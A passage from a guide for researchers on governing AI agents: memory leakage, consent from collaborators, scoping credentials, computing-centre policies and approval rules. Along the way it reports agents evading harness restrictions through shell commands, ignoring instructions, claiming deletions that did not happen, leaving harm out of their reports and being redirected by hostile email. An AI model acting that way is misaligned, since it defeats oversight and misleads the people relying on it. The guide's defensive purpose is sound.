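An agent with memory can leak material months after reading it and in another project, whereas an agent without memory can leak it only while the material is in its context. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a stored memory from one area inappropriately affects an answer in another, where it is irrelevant.

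In research, leaked unpublished work can look like the agent's own good idea. Suppose the agent notes an unusual statistical method from the partners' draft. In the spring, the postdoc asks it for help with a grant application she is writing with a different group, and it suggests the method. She doesn't recognise it as the partners' and puts it in the application. She has used their unpublished work without credit, and she and the partners may never find out how it happened.

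Deleting the draft may not solve this, because the agent may have already used it to produce other material. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports a test in which deleting the stored record made no difference, and the information remained in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, found much the same in six memory systems. After a source was deleted or corrected, or a tool it described had changed, 70% to 94% of the affected items in memory remained available. The team's method records which notes came from which source. When a source is removed, the method withdraws everything made from that source, then rebuilds only what the remaining sources support. This reduced the figure to zero, but the team assumed in the test that the record was complete.

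Asking the agent to forget is no more reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 135 requests to forget. A system passed only if it had stored the information, removed it on request, kept unrelated memories, could still learn similar facts and did not reveal the information under indirect questions or tricks. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests, and most never passed. The standard is strict, but the failures were serious. Systems either left the information recoverable with simple tricks or deleted far more than the user had asked. The assistant in these scripted conversations confirmed every request, so a reply such as "I've removed that" is not evidence of deletion.

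According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, a ChatGPT user can delete saved memories and chats but has to deal with memory, chat history, files and connected apps separately. If the partners ask the postdoc to remove their draft, she may have to check all four, as well as any backups of her own.

Omakase had a milder version of the problem. One participant was surprised by how often its suggestions referred to ideas no longer in the current draft. This is a nuisance for the author, but it would break a promise to a collaborator who had asked for a paragraph to be removed.

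### Confidential peer review

Owners can consent to most uses of their unpublished work, but peer review gives them almost no chance to do so. Reviewers see their competitors' best ideas, usually anonymously, and cannot ask an applicant for permission without revealing their own identity. Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of informational norms that professions have made explicit. The confidentiality rules of peer review are probably the closest equivalent in research.

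NIH prohibits its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications and contract proposals or to write critiques of them, and treats such use as a breach of confidentiality. The ban also covers summaries, since summarising an application is a way of analysing it.

A reviewer who uses an agent could breach confidentiality without meaning to use AI for the review. If the postdoc saves an application in her documents folder, an agent looking for something else may open it and send its text to the model provider. The wording of the ban might not cover this, because nobody was analysing the application, but an outside company would still have received the applicant's ideas.

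Journals and conferences set their own rules, and a reviewer needs to check them for each manuscript. Permission to polish the language of a review may not cover giving an agent the manuscript. Unless the rules clearly allow an agent to read the manuscript, the postdoc should keep it where no agent can open it, as she would an NIH application. She should do the same with the invitation and any correspondence with the editor.

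### Asking the partner university

No software will ask a researcher's partners for their consent on her behalf. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people besides their main user. The consent controls that researchers had built and tested dealt with cameras and microphones, for example by cropping an image before upload or filtering out a bystander's voice. For people whose emails and documents are in someone else's account, the best way to ask for consent is still a message from a colleague.

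Before writing it, the postdoc should separate her material by project. Stanford University recommends giving agents access only to specific folders and limited mailboxes. She can create a folder containing only the files for this paper. Mailbox permissions may not let her restrict the agent to one topic, so she could use a separate address for the project and connect the agent only to that.

She may then find that the agent doesn't need the partners' material. In the invented case, it needed only the name of a statistical model and a list of variables, which she could have typed into her request in two lines. Typing in the details is often quicker than asking for permission, and it leaves none of the partners' material to delete later.

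| Material | Whose agreement she needs | What she can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint draft | All the co-authors | Tell the agent the few facts it needs |
| Grant plan | All the applicants | Use the agent only on sections she wrote |
| Lab notebook | The person who keeps it and the principal investigator | Give the agent her own entries |
| Shared folder | Everyone whose files are in it | Copy her own files to a separate folder |
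| Chat channel | Its members | Leave the agent out of the channel |
| Mailbox | Too many people to ask | Connect only a project address |
| Work under peer review | The funder or journal, whose rules decide | Keep it away from the agent |

Asking is not always the fairest course. The student on sick leave depends on the group and may not feel free to refuse, so the postdoc should simply keep that correspondence out of the agent's reach. The partners are in a stronger position, and she could send them this:

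> We would like to use an AI agent to help rerun the main analysis. It would read your draft and our emails about the paper. The company that runs the model would receive that text and keep it for 30 days, but would not train on it. We would delete the agent's notes when the paper comes out. Could you check with your co-authors and your university, and tell us whether you agree to all, part or none of this? We will keep your material away from the agent until you reply.

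The 30 days and the promise about training are invented, and she would have to take the real terms from her university's contract. The request mentions the partners' university because an employer may forbid what its staff would allow, as some of the researchers whom Siangliulue and colleagues approached had found. It also treats silence as a refusal. The partners may accept only part of the plan, such as letting the agent read the emails but not the draft.

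She should save the answer in the project folder, with the date, the names of those who agreed and any conditions. Otherwise a student who takes over the analysis next year will see only that the agent has access and assume that somebody approved it. If she later changes to another company's model or turns on memory, the partners' answer no longer covers her use and she has to ask again.

Stanford University also advises users to disable or limit memory where they can, and to keep sensitive data out of an agent's long-term notes. If the project needs notes, the postdoc can keep them in the project folder, where they are easy to find when the project ends, and stop the agent from reading them during other work. Deleting the whole folder is less selective than asking the agent to forget one paper, but it is much easier to check.

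When the collaboration ends, she should disconnect the agent from the shared folder and the project address, and delete its notes, saved conversations and uploaded files, including the copies in her backups. She can then start a new session and ask about something that appeared only in the draft. If the agent answers correctly, a copy has survived somewhere. Failing to answer doesn't prove that every copy is gone, because some of the systems that Xie and colleagues tested revealed "forgotten" information only when asked indirectly.

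## Giving the agent accounts and credentials

Suppose the partner university agrees to only part of the postdoc's request and lets her agent read the emails about the paper but not the draft. She could tell the agent not to read the draft, but the rebuilt incidents described earlier showed that agents don't reliably follow such rules. It is safer to make sure none of the agent's credentials gives it access to the draft.

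### Three arrangements

An agent can use the researcher's own login, a delegated token that grants part of her access, or its own service account.

| | Her login | A delegated token | A service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything she can | The part of her access that the scope covers | What someone has shared with the account |
| What the logs show | Her name | Usually her name and the program's | The account's name, but not necessarily who gave the instruction |
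| How she withdraws access | She ends her sessions, changes her password and replaces her keys, which interrupts her own work | She revokes one token | An administrator disables the account |
| What it costs to set up | Nothing | Minutes, if the service offers a suitable scope | A request to IT, some paperwork and a wait |

Letting the agent use the postdoc's login is the easiest choice. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that giving agents personal or work credentials has quickly become common, and calls credential sharing a bad idea in every context. The main objection is that sharing destroys accountability. If the agent emails the figures to the wrong person, the mail server records that the postdoc sent them. She can't prove that she didn't, and someone who did misuse an account could falsely blame an agent.

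She could run the agent in a container, which would let it see only the files she chooses on the cluster, but its commands would still appear under her name.

A service account keeps an agent's actions separate from those of the person using it. RSpace's *Research documentation in the age of AI* (2026) describes how this works on the RSpace research documentation platform. The group creates a user account for the agent, adds it to a project and shares documents with it as they would with a new colleague. The platform records the agent's actions under that account and keeps earlier versions of what it changes. RSpace has an interest in recommending its product, but a group could do much the same in any system with separate accounts and a reliable record of actions and changes.

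A shared agent, though, might give a student a file that she can't open herself, because the agent's account can open it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests giving every agent its own identity and, when it works for one person, adding that person's identity to each request. The agent can then do only what both of them may do, and the logs show both names. If the agent can open the data and methods folders, and the student can open methods and figures, the agent can open only the methods folder for her.

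Thakker would let the agent act under its own identity alone when the work belongs to the organisation rather than one person. In a research group, that might be a nightly check for corrupted files. The postdoc's rerun is for one person, so by this test the logs should show her name beside the agent's.

Service accounts can also remain active after they are no longer needed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes pilot projects that end while the agent remains and its credential keeps its original scope. This could easily happen in a research group, where the postdoc who requested the account may leave after two years. Giving the account an end date and a second named owner would make this less likely.

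Most groups will probably need a mixture of access methods, because mail, storage and code services commonly offer delegated tokens, but a cluster that people reach by SSH may offer only a personal login or a service account.

### Delegation step by step

Much delegated access to web services uses OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to an account without the owner's password. It also underlies the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, explain. In a typical case, the postdoc connects her agent to a storage service like this:

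1. The harness opens the storage service's login page in her browser and states which scopes it wants.
2. She logs in on that page, so the harness never receives her password. The service names the program and the access it wants, and she consents or refuses.
3. The service returns a one-time code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. The harness often receives a refresh token too, which can obtain new access tokens without asking her again.
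4. The harness attaches the access token to each request. The service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service, and that its scope covers the operation.
5. After the access token expires, the service rejects it, and the harness uses the refresh token to get another. Many services issue a new refresh token each time and cancel the old one. If the old one turns up again, someone may have copied it.
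6. When the work is finished, she revokes the program's access in her account settings, and the refresh token stops working.

Revoking an access token may not cut off the agent immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date but not whether its owner has revoked it, so a token with an hour left can keep working for that hour. Revocation also does nothing about files the agent has already read or copied.

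An ordinary access token is a bearer token, meaning it works for anyone who presents it. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties the token to a private key on the harness's machine. The harness signs each request with that key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker takes over the agent itself, because the harness would sign the attacker's requests too.

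Agents often start helper agents, and each may need some access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that authority should shrink each time one party passes it to another. If the postdoc's agent can edit the project folder and starts a helper to check the references, the helper should get permission only to read the bibliography. The main agent can do this by exchanging its token for a narrower one, if the service allows it.

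Even a narrow token can permit actions the agent isn't authorised to take. If the postdoc has consented to a scope that lets a program send mail, the service would accept a message to a journalist as well as one to her co-authors. The harness holds the token and the model chooses the recipient, but the mail service checks only whether the token permits sending mail. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program ask for more specific permissions. In principle, the postdoc could then approve mail to four named people, but her mail service would have to support that restriction, and the Gmail scopes described earlier are much coarser.

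### Forty folders for ninety days

Suppose the postdoc creates a token in a hurry, giving the agent all 40 folders in her storage for 90 days. For the rerun, it needs one folder for two hours. Multiplying the number of folders by the number of hours gives a rough measure of exposure:

| Token | Folders | Hours | Folder-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All folders for 90 days | 40 | 2,160 | 86,400 |
| One folder for 90 days | 1 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
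| All folders for two hours | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| One folder for two hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The token she created has 43,200 times the exposure of the one she needed. If someone finds a copy in an old log on day 30, the token will still work for 60 more days, or 57,600 folder-hours. The shorter token would have expired on the first afternoon.

Measured in folder-hours, shortening the token's life cuts exposure by a factor of 1,080, while reducing the number of folders cuts it by a factor of 40. But this measure can understate the value of a smaller scope, because a program can copy 40 folders in much less than two hours. If hostile text redirects the agent while the token in the third row (80 folder-hours) is valid, the agent could compromise everything the postdoc has stored. Only limiting the token to one folder would protect the other 39. A short life mainly protects against someone finding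 the token later.

The measure also counts a folder with participants' names in it the same as one with conference posters, and permission to delete the same as permission to read. It does not show whether a folder contains the key to another system.

If the harness holds a refresh token and uses it to renew a two-hour access token around the clock for 90 days, the agent can access that one folder for 2,160 hours instead of 2. A stray copy of one access token would still expire quickly, but anyone who copied the refresh token might be able to keep renewing access. Thakker told Help Net Security that a refresh token stored beside an agent amounts to a long-lived secret.

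### Agent identity standards in 2026

OAuth can already supply narrow, short-lived tokens that a user can revoke. It is less good at recording that an agent acted, which agent it was and whom it acted for, especially when the request passes through several programs. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents and their users expect finer control than current systems provide.

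NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began its work on this with the February concept paper, which was mostly a list of questions. One was how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The postdoc has this problem. She knows the agent must rerun the analysis, but not whether it will need an older version of the script from another folder. If she grants too little access, the agent gets stuck, and the tests by Jha and colleagues suggest it may then look for a way around the restriction.

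NIST received about 650 emailed responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a talk at Authenticate 2026, an industry conference, by Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme. He said that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or develop something new, and that more of them favoured adapting. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which apply to access tokens generally.

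Ten principles followed on 27 October, from Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an identity of its own that people can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with worked examples, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

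The proposals based on OAuth are less settled. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops internet standards from Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit. A draft is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as work in progress, according to the standard notice in IETF drafts such as *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026).

The draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed changing the consent step so that the request names the agent and the user consents to that agent, not just to the application around it. A later version (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) expired in February 2026. The draft *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) relies mostly on existing mechanisms and covers identifying the agent, obtaining consent, tying tokens to one service and one holder, exchanging them for narrower ones, and replacing refresh tokens safely.

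A July draft by Kasselman (2026) distinguishes an agent that acts on a user's delegated authority from one that obtains its own authority, much like the difference between the postdoc's token and a service account. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several steps. These proposals overlap, and a university can't yet buy a product that follows an agreed standard for all of this. Even OAuth 2.1, on which MCP bases its authorisation, was still a draft in early 2026 (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*).

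A research group can set an expiry date for the agent's credentials and limit its access to one folder without waiting for the draft standards. The standards matter more for collaborations, in which the partner university's storage would have to recognise the postdoc's agent and identify who sent it. NIST's concept paper excluded outside agents from untrusted sources from the project's first stage, so standards for collaborations may take longer than those for agents inside one organisation.

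### How secrets leak

Even a correctly scoped token can leak, and an agent creates more places for that to happen. Suppose the postdoc pastes an access key into the chat so that the agent can download a public dataset. At every step, the harness sends the conversation, including the key, to the model provider. If the harness saves conversations, the key also ends up in a file in her home directory.

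A researcher can expose a key without typing it into a prompt. The agent may open a configuration file to find out why a download failed, which sends everything in the file to the model. An error report may contain the whole failed request, including the token.

On a cluster, other users may also see secrets. The *AI agent guide* in a preview version of the user guide for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, warns that command-line agents may expose the commands they run to others on the same machine. A key typed as part of a command could therefore appear in another user's list of running processes, and it may also remain in the command history.

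An agent with persistent memory may record how it logged in, including the key, and read that note in another project months later. Generated code is riskier than memory because people share it. An agent may write the key into a script to make it work, and the postdoc's agent pushes scripts to a repository when a job finishes. Deleting the line later doesn't remove it from the repository's history, so she has to revoke the key.

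NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, logs and Markdown files, the plain-text format that many agents use for instructions and notes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Companies that sell key scanners publish counts, but these should be read with caution because larger numbers help sell scanners. The best independent evidence on agents is still the run in which Jha and colleagues' agent printed its environment, including the OpenAI key. One run can't show how often agents leak keys in research groups.

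That case also shows a weakness in Aalto University's otherwise sensible advice on storing credentials. The university tells users to keep them out of repositories, prompts, agents' instruction files, command histories and command-line arguments. It suggests using the agent's secret store or environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Environment variables keep a key out of shared code, but an agent that can run commands can usually print them. The university's sample rules for agents forbid reading or printing credentials. Such a rule is worth including, but it works only if the agent follows it.

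### Keeping the secret in another program

An agent can't print a key it never receives, so one design puts a separate program, often called a proxy or broker, between the agent and the service. To upload a file, for example, the agent sends the proxy a request without a credential. The proxy checks which agent sent the request and whether that agent is allowed to make it, then obtains a short-lived token, attaches it and forwards the request. It removes anything secret from the service's response before returning it to the agent. The hospital in Taiwan used a similar arrangement to keep patient records from its agent.

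Thakker recommends combining the proxy with short-lived tokens, because the proxy makes a leak less likely and the short lifetime limits the damage if a token leaks anyway. Some older services accept only permanent keys, and for those a proxy is the only way to keep the key from the agent.

The agent and the program that holds the credentials have to be properly separate. RSpace recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, which keeps the user's credentials on her own machine and away from the AI tool and its provider. That works well for an agent that can use only the tools offered to it. But an agent that can also run commands on that machine under her account may be able to open the file where the server stores them. Thakker likewise argues that putting a secret in a vault on the agent's own machine only moves it.

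Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes a stricter design that uses three containers. The first holds the agent, which the other two treat as untrusted. The second holds a hardened broker, and the third runs the privileged actions. The design is intended for software development, and most research groups would need help to set it up. A university could run one broker for many groups, but attackers would then have more reason to target it because it could reach all the groups' accounts.

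Keeping the key secret doesn't stop an agent from misusing it through the proxy. Suppose a hostile email leads the postdoc's agent to forward the partners' messages to a stranger. The proxy attaches her mail token as usual and the mail service sends the messages, even though nobody has stolen the token. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none.

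The proxy should attach each key only to requests for the service that key belongs to. Otherwise, a hostile page could direct the agent to an attacker's server, and the proxy would send the key there. The proxy also needs to identify which agent is making each request, because if all of a group's agents share one credential behind the proxy, the service's logs won't show which one made a request.

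A group without a proxy can have a person use some credentials instead of giving them to the agent. Aalto University and LUMI both advise users to ask the agent which commands to run in Git, the program that records and publishes versions of code, and then run the commands themselves, so the agent never needs the repository login. This would be tedious for something the postdoc does fifty times a day, but publishing code once a week takes her only a moment, and she can check the code first.

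### Does an agent count as account sharing?

Computing centres had rules against sharing accounts long before anyone ran agents on them. At OLCF, the supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, only the person named in the application may use an account, and OLCF immediately disables any account it finds being shared. Under NERSC's *Account Policies*, a user who shares a password loses access to every username they own. Their principal investigator or an authorised project manager then has to explain in a memo why it happened and promise that it won't happen again.

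These rules are about people sharing accounts. NERSC defines sharing as a person other than the registered owner logging in, and it separately permits coding agents, so an agent that works inside its user's own session seems to be allowed there. OLCF's policy doesn't mention agents. Its ban on more than one person using an account doesn't obviously cover a program, but the phrase "exclusive use" might, so it's worth asking OLCF.

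ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) addresses the question more directly. ACCESS gives US researchers time on computers at many centres. Its users must not let any other person use their accounts at these centres, "nor automated processes not initiated by you". An agent is an automated process, so whether it may use an account depends on who initiated it. When the postdoc types a request and the agent submits a job, she has initiated the process. The same is probably true of a nightly run that she scheduled, even though she is asleep when it starts.

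The case is less clear if the agent starts whenever an email arrives. She set up the trigger, but a message from a collaborator, or possibly a stranger, starts each run, so an administrator could reasonably decide that the sender initiated the process. If a colleague can instruct the agent through a shared chat channel, that colleague is in effect using her account, which the rule forbids.

ACCESS also allows users to enter their ACCESS credentials only on its own sites and on centres' systems that accept them. The postdoc therefore can't paste her password into the agent's chat, even for a task she started. She can log in herself and then start the agent. If a centre requires a second factor, such as a code from her phone, she should enter that herself too, because an agent that could generate the codes would defeat their purpose.

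A researcher's own agent can therefore comply with the ACCESS rule as long as she starts its runs, nobody else can instruct it, and it never holds her password. But users must also follow the policies of the centre that owns the machine, and those may be stricter.

LUMI's guide treats it as credential sharing when a third party starts work under a user's account. A tool on the postdoc's laptop may send commands to LUMI if it runs under a user ID that only she can use. A server she doesn't control may not send commands, and neither may an outside service that connects through a tunnel to a program she runs on LUMI. A cloud-hosted agent with her SSH key would break this rule even if she had started the task herself. The ACCESS clause is mainly about who started the process, while LUMI's rule also covers who controls the machine that sends the commands.

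LUMI adapted its guide from Aalto University's, and both are written for agents that work under the researcher's account. UFIT Research Computing, which runs the University of Florida's cluster, instead offers service accounts for running workflows and applications and for transferring data from outside.

| | Aalto University | LUMI | University of Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The researcher's own | The researcher's own | A service account is available for automated work |
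| Permission | No officially approved way to use agents, but staff ask users to tell them which agent they run | Users must check that each tool complies with the terms of use | Staff approve each service account after seeing the project's duration and documentation |
| Agents hosted elsewhere | Warnings about what reaches the model provider | Forbidden if an outside server can start work on LUMI | No specific rule, but a ban on models from China, Russia and five other countries |
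| Repository login | Preferably not available to the agent | Avoid giving it to the agent | No specific rule |

Aalto University's approach suits a researcher who watches the agent while it works. The logs record the agent's actions under her name, which is then roughly accurate, and staff offer to go through the logs with her if something goes wrong. The approach is less suited to unattended work, and both Aalto University and LUMI warn against relying on long unsupervised sessions on the login machines.

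Florida's service accounts are a better fit for repeated runs, because whoever requests one must describe the work and say how long it will last. The accounts are non-interactive, so people can't log in to them as they would to their own. However, the policy doesn't mention language-model agents. Staff who approved "workflow execution" might have expected the same steps each night, as in a conventional workflow, but an agent may choose different ones. The postdoc should therefore describe the agent in her request instead of relying on the general category.

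For her own project, she could give the agent one token that opens only the separate project mailbox suggested earlier, another that opens one storage folder for the afternoon, and a third that lets it propose code changes without publishing them. On the cluster, she would log in herself and start the agent in a container that contains only the project directory. The agent would get no credential for the genomic data or the partners' draft. If she later wants the analysis to run every night, she can ask for a service account that expires when the paper comes out.

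## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The postdoc's agent now holds credentials that cover only its own project. It can still do harm there, for instance by deleting a year of results or submitting the same job a thousand times. She could make it ask before every step, but one task can take hundreds of steps and she would soon stop reading the requests. If she only checks the work afterwards, she may find a mistake she can no longer reverse. She therefore has to decide which actions need her approval.

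### Four questions about an action

Four questions sort most actions. Can someone undo it? Whom does it affect? How far can it spread? Does it disclose anything?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important property of an action because an error does less harm if it can be undone. If the agent spoils a figure, for example, a postdoc who can restore the old one loses only the minute it takes to do so. The paper also considers whether an attacker could have influenced the agent's input. By that standard, an ordinary edit deserves a closer look if the agent has just read a stranger's email.

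Whether someone can undo an action often depends on preparation. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tools into classes from R0 to R4 by labels describing what each tool does. Read-only tools are R0. Tools that change things only within a closed environment are R1, or R3 if they are destructive. Tools that act on outside systems are R4, as are any without a trusted label. The software that the paper evaluates asks the user about any action in R2 or above. A group can move an action down to R1 by saving the earlier state first, as long as it specifies what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

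A saved copy can't undo a disclosure. If the agent sends a file to the wrong person, that person has it even if the group kept a copy. *Can You Undo It?* therefore keeps a disclosure, a payment or a change of access in the same class even when there is a saved copy.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions in a similar way for banks. It rates opening a pull request (a proposed code change) as reversible, merging the code as semi-reversible and notifying a customer as hard to reverse. Its highest class, "amplifying", covers creating further agents and giving them credentials. Approving an amplifying action may set off many others that nobody has approved.

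### Five common actions

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it affect, and how far can it spread? | Does it disclose anything? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | There is nothing to restore | Whoever the text belongs to or describes | Yes, if the text goes to a model provider | Free in cleared folders, blocked elsewhere |
| Editing | Yes, if an earlier version exists | Everyone who uses the file | Not by itself | Free in the project folder, ask elsewhere |
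| Deleting | Only from a backup or snapshot | Everyone who needs the file, and one wrong pattern can match thousands | No | Ask, unless a fresh snapshot exists |
| Submitting a job | She can cancel it but can't recover the computing time | Other users in the queue, and one job can start more | Only if the script sends data out | Ask, and set a time limit |
| Changing permissions | The setting, but not what people read meanwhile | Everyone who gains or loses access | Often | Always ask |

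Users tend to think it is safe to let an agent read files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Yet 62% would never let an agent open sensitive data. Both answers make sense, because the risk depends on what the file contains and whether its text goes to a model provider. Approving access to each file would be too tedious, so the postdoc should set the rule in advance and let the agent read only material that is allowed to go to the provider.

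Deletion is often permanent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. People are more likely to report serious harm than minor harm, so the true share of unrecoverable harm is probably lower. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. A person glancing at that command could easily have approved it.

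Jobs are harder to sort because a job contains other actions. The postdoc may approve "submit the analysis" without noticing that the script starts by clearing the results folder. Her approval is useful only if she has seen the script as well as the command that submits it.

A change to folder permissions can look easier to undo than it is. If an agent opens a folder to the whole university overnight, a researcher can close it again in seconds, but she may never learn who copied the contents.

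### What four sets of rules require

Institutions draw the line in different places, and two university computing centres, Arizona's and Purdue's, come close to opposite answers.

| | Arizona | Purdue | Stanford | Pegasus AI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | Allowed under direct supervision | Confirm before overwriting data | Not on the list of actions to confirm | Free in the user's workflow and data directories |
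| Deleting files | Never unsupervised | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm outside those directories |
| Submitting jobs | Explicit approval | Allowed through the scheduler, with a time limit | Not mentioned | Always confirm |
| Repeated action without approval | Banned | Not banned | Advice to limit autonomy | A possible setting, but not the default |

The University of Arizona prohibits autonomous workflows on its clusters, such as an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and repeats, or one that resubmits jobs based on earlier results. An agent also may not create or direct other agents by itself. *Agentic AI*, a shorter version of the university's rules, allows an agent to run commands or submit jobs only if the user explicitly approves what it is about to do.

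Under Arizona's rules, safeguards that exist only in a prompt don't count as human oversight, so a researcher can't comply by telling the agent to be careful. Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 290 reports supports this rule. In 56 reports, the model had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the agent's working text when condensing a long session, so the model could not have followed it.

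Arizona's reasons for the ban are that agents behave unpredictably, they may get around safeguards, and staff may struggle to reconstruct what an agent did. Many researchers also share the machines, so one person's runaway agent can damage other people's work. The policy lets staff stop a suspicious process before they know what its user intended. A flat ban makes that easier because staff don't have to judge whether a particular loop is dangerous.

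However, the ban makes coding agents much less useful, since their value comes largely from being able to test and repair their own work. At Arizona, the postdoc's agent could propose a fix for a failed job, but she would have to approve each new attempt. The ban applies to both an agent repairing a plotting script in an otherwise empty folder and one reorganising shared storage.

Purdue RCAC allows agents but requires them to pause before any destructive or hard-to-undo step, including deleting files, overwriting data, cancelling other users' jobs and changing permissions on shared paths. Users must configure the harness to show a prompt before these actions, and the centre publishes settings that block the most dangerous ones outright. Substantial computation must go through the job scheduler with a time limit, which restricts how much a forgotten job can consume.

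Purdue reasons that researchers will use agents anyway and that a centre can make the agents safer by giving them good information. In his slides, Lentner summarises the approach as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition" and offers the working hypothesis that agents are mostly harmless if the centre shapes their context. Purdue RCAC therefore publishes the context files and harness settings that it installs on each cluster. An agent can ignore the context files, which is the weakness Arizona identifies. The harness settings are stronger, although Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent used an ordinary shell command to get past a restriction on the harness's own tools.

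Stanford University's guidance, which covers general university work as well as computing, advises users to require confirmation before an agent sends messages, changes permissions, publishes content, deletes anything, deploys code or makes purchases. It also recommends trial runs, small batches before large ones, and more checking when the possible impact is greater. Starting with a small batch takes little effort and limits how many items a mistake affects. If the agent is going to rename 5,000 files, the postdoc can inspect the first ten before it renames the rest.

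Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a web platform on which agents build and run scientific workflows. It has three levels of autonomy:

- At *assist*, the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user applies.
- At *approve*, the default, the agent edits files and runs commands itself but asks before the more consequential ones.
- At *autopilot*, it acts without confirmation.

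By default, the agent can read event records, logs and documentation, and edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories, without approval. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because it could otherwise change its own configuration and loosen the rules it works under. It also asks before every workflow submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

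One case suggests that requiring approval doesn't slow people down much. Two runs of a workflow that reconstructs images of the black hole M87 had failed. The agent found that some software images were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. But Thareja and colleagues chose the case themselves, and the platform's users so far are mainly its developers and collaborators who already know the software.

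The platform's operators have not moved any kind of action to autopilot, on the principle that "Autonomy must follow evidence". To learn which actions succeed without correction, the platform records what happens after each failed run and asks for feedback on whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. The operators had no such feedback to report when the paper appeared. Records like these are a better basis for relaxing a rule than a general feeling that the agent has been doing well, and a research group could keep a simpler version in a spreadsheet.

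Other research facilities support using agents within limits. CHTC, the high-throughput computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggests using agents to prepare and troubleshoot jobs but not to run the scientific workload directly. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed for visiting scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility in Germany. The design requirements include human approval for sensitive actions. After testing a first prototype, the team concluded that the next one should also support explicit approval for running code on the cluster.

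### Whether a person can stay involved throughout

All of these rules depend on someone having time to answer. At a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026), Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would let agents do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop.

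A research group has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the postdoc started using an agent to save time. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one practitioner complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose. But Rojas's alternative relies partly on the agent's own reports, and in the tests described earlier, agents often left harm out of their reports. Monitoring also doesn't help with an irreversible action unless someone can stop it in time. Rojas's argument works well for routine steps, but Phogat's is hard to answer for the few actions that are irreversible.

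### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may have stronger opinions about plans, though a plan in ordinary language is also easier to assess than a command.

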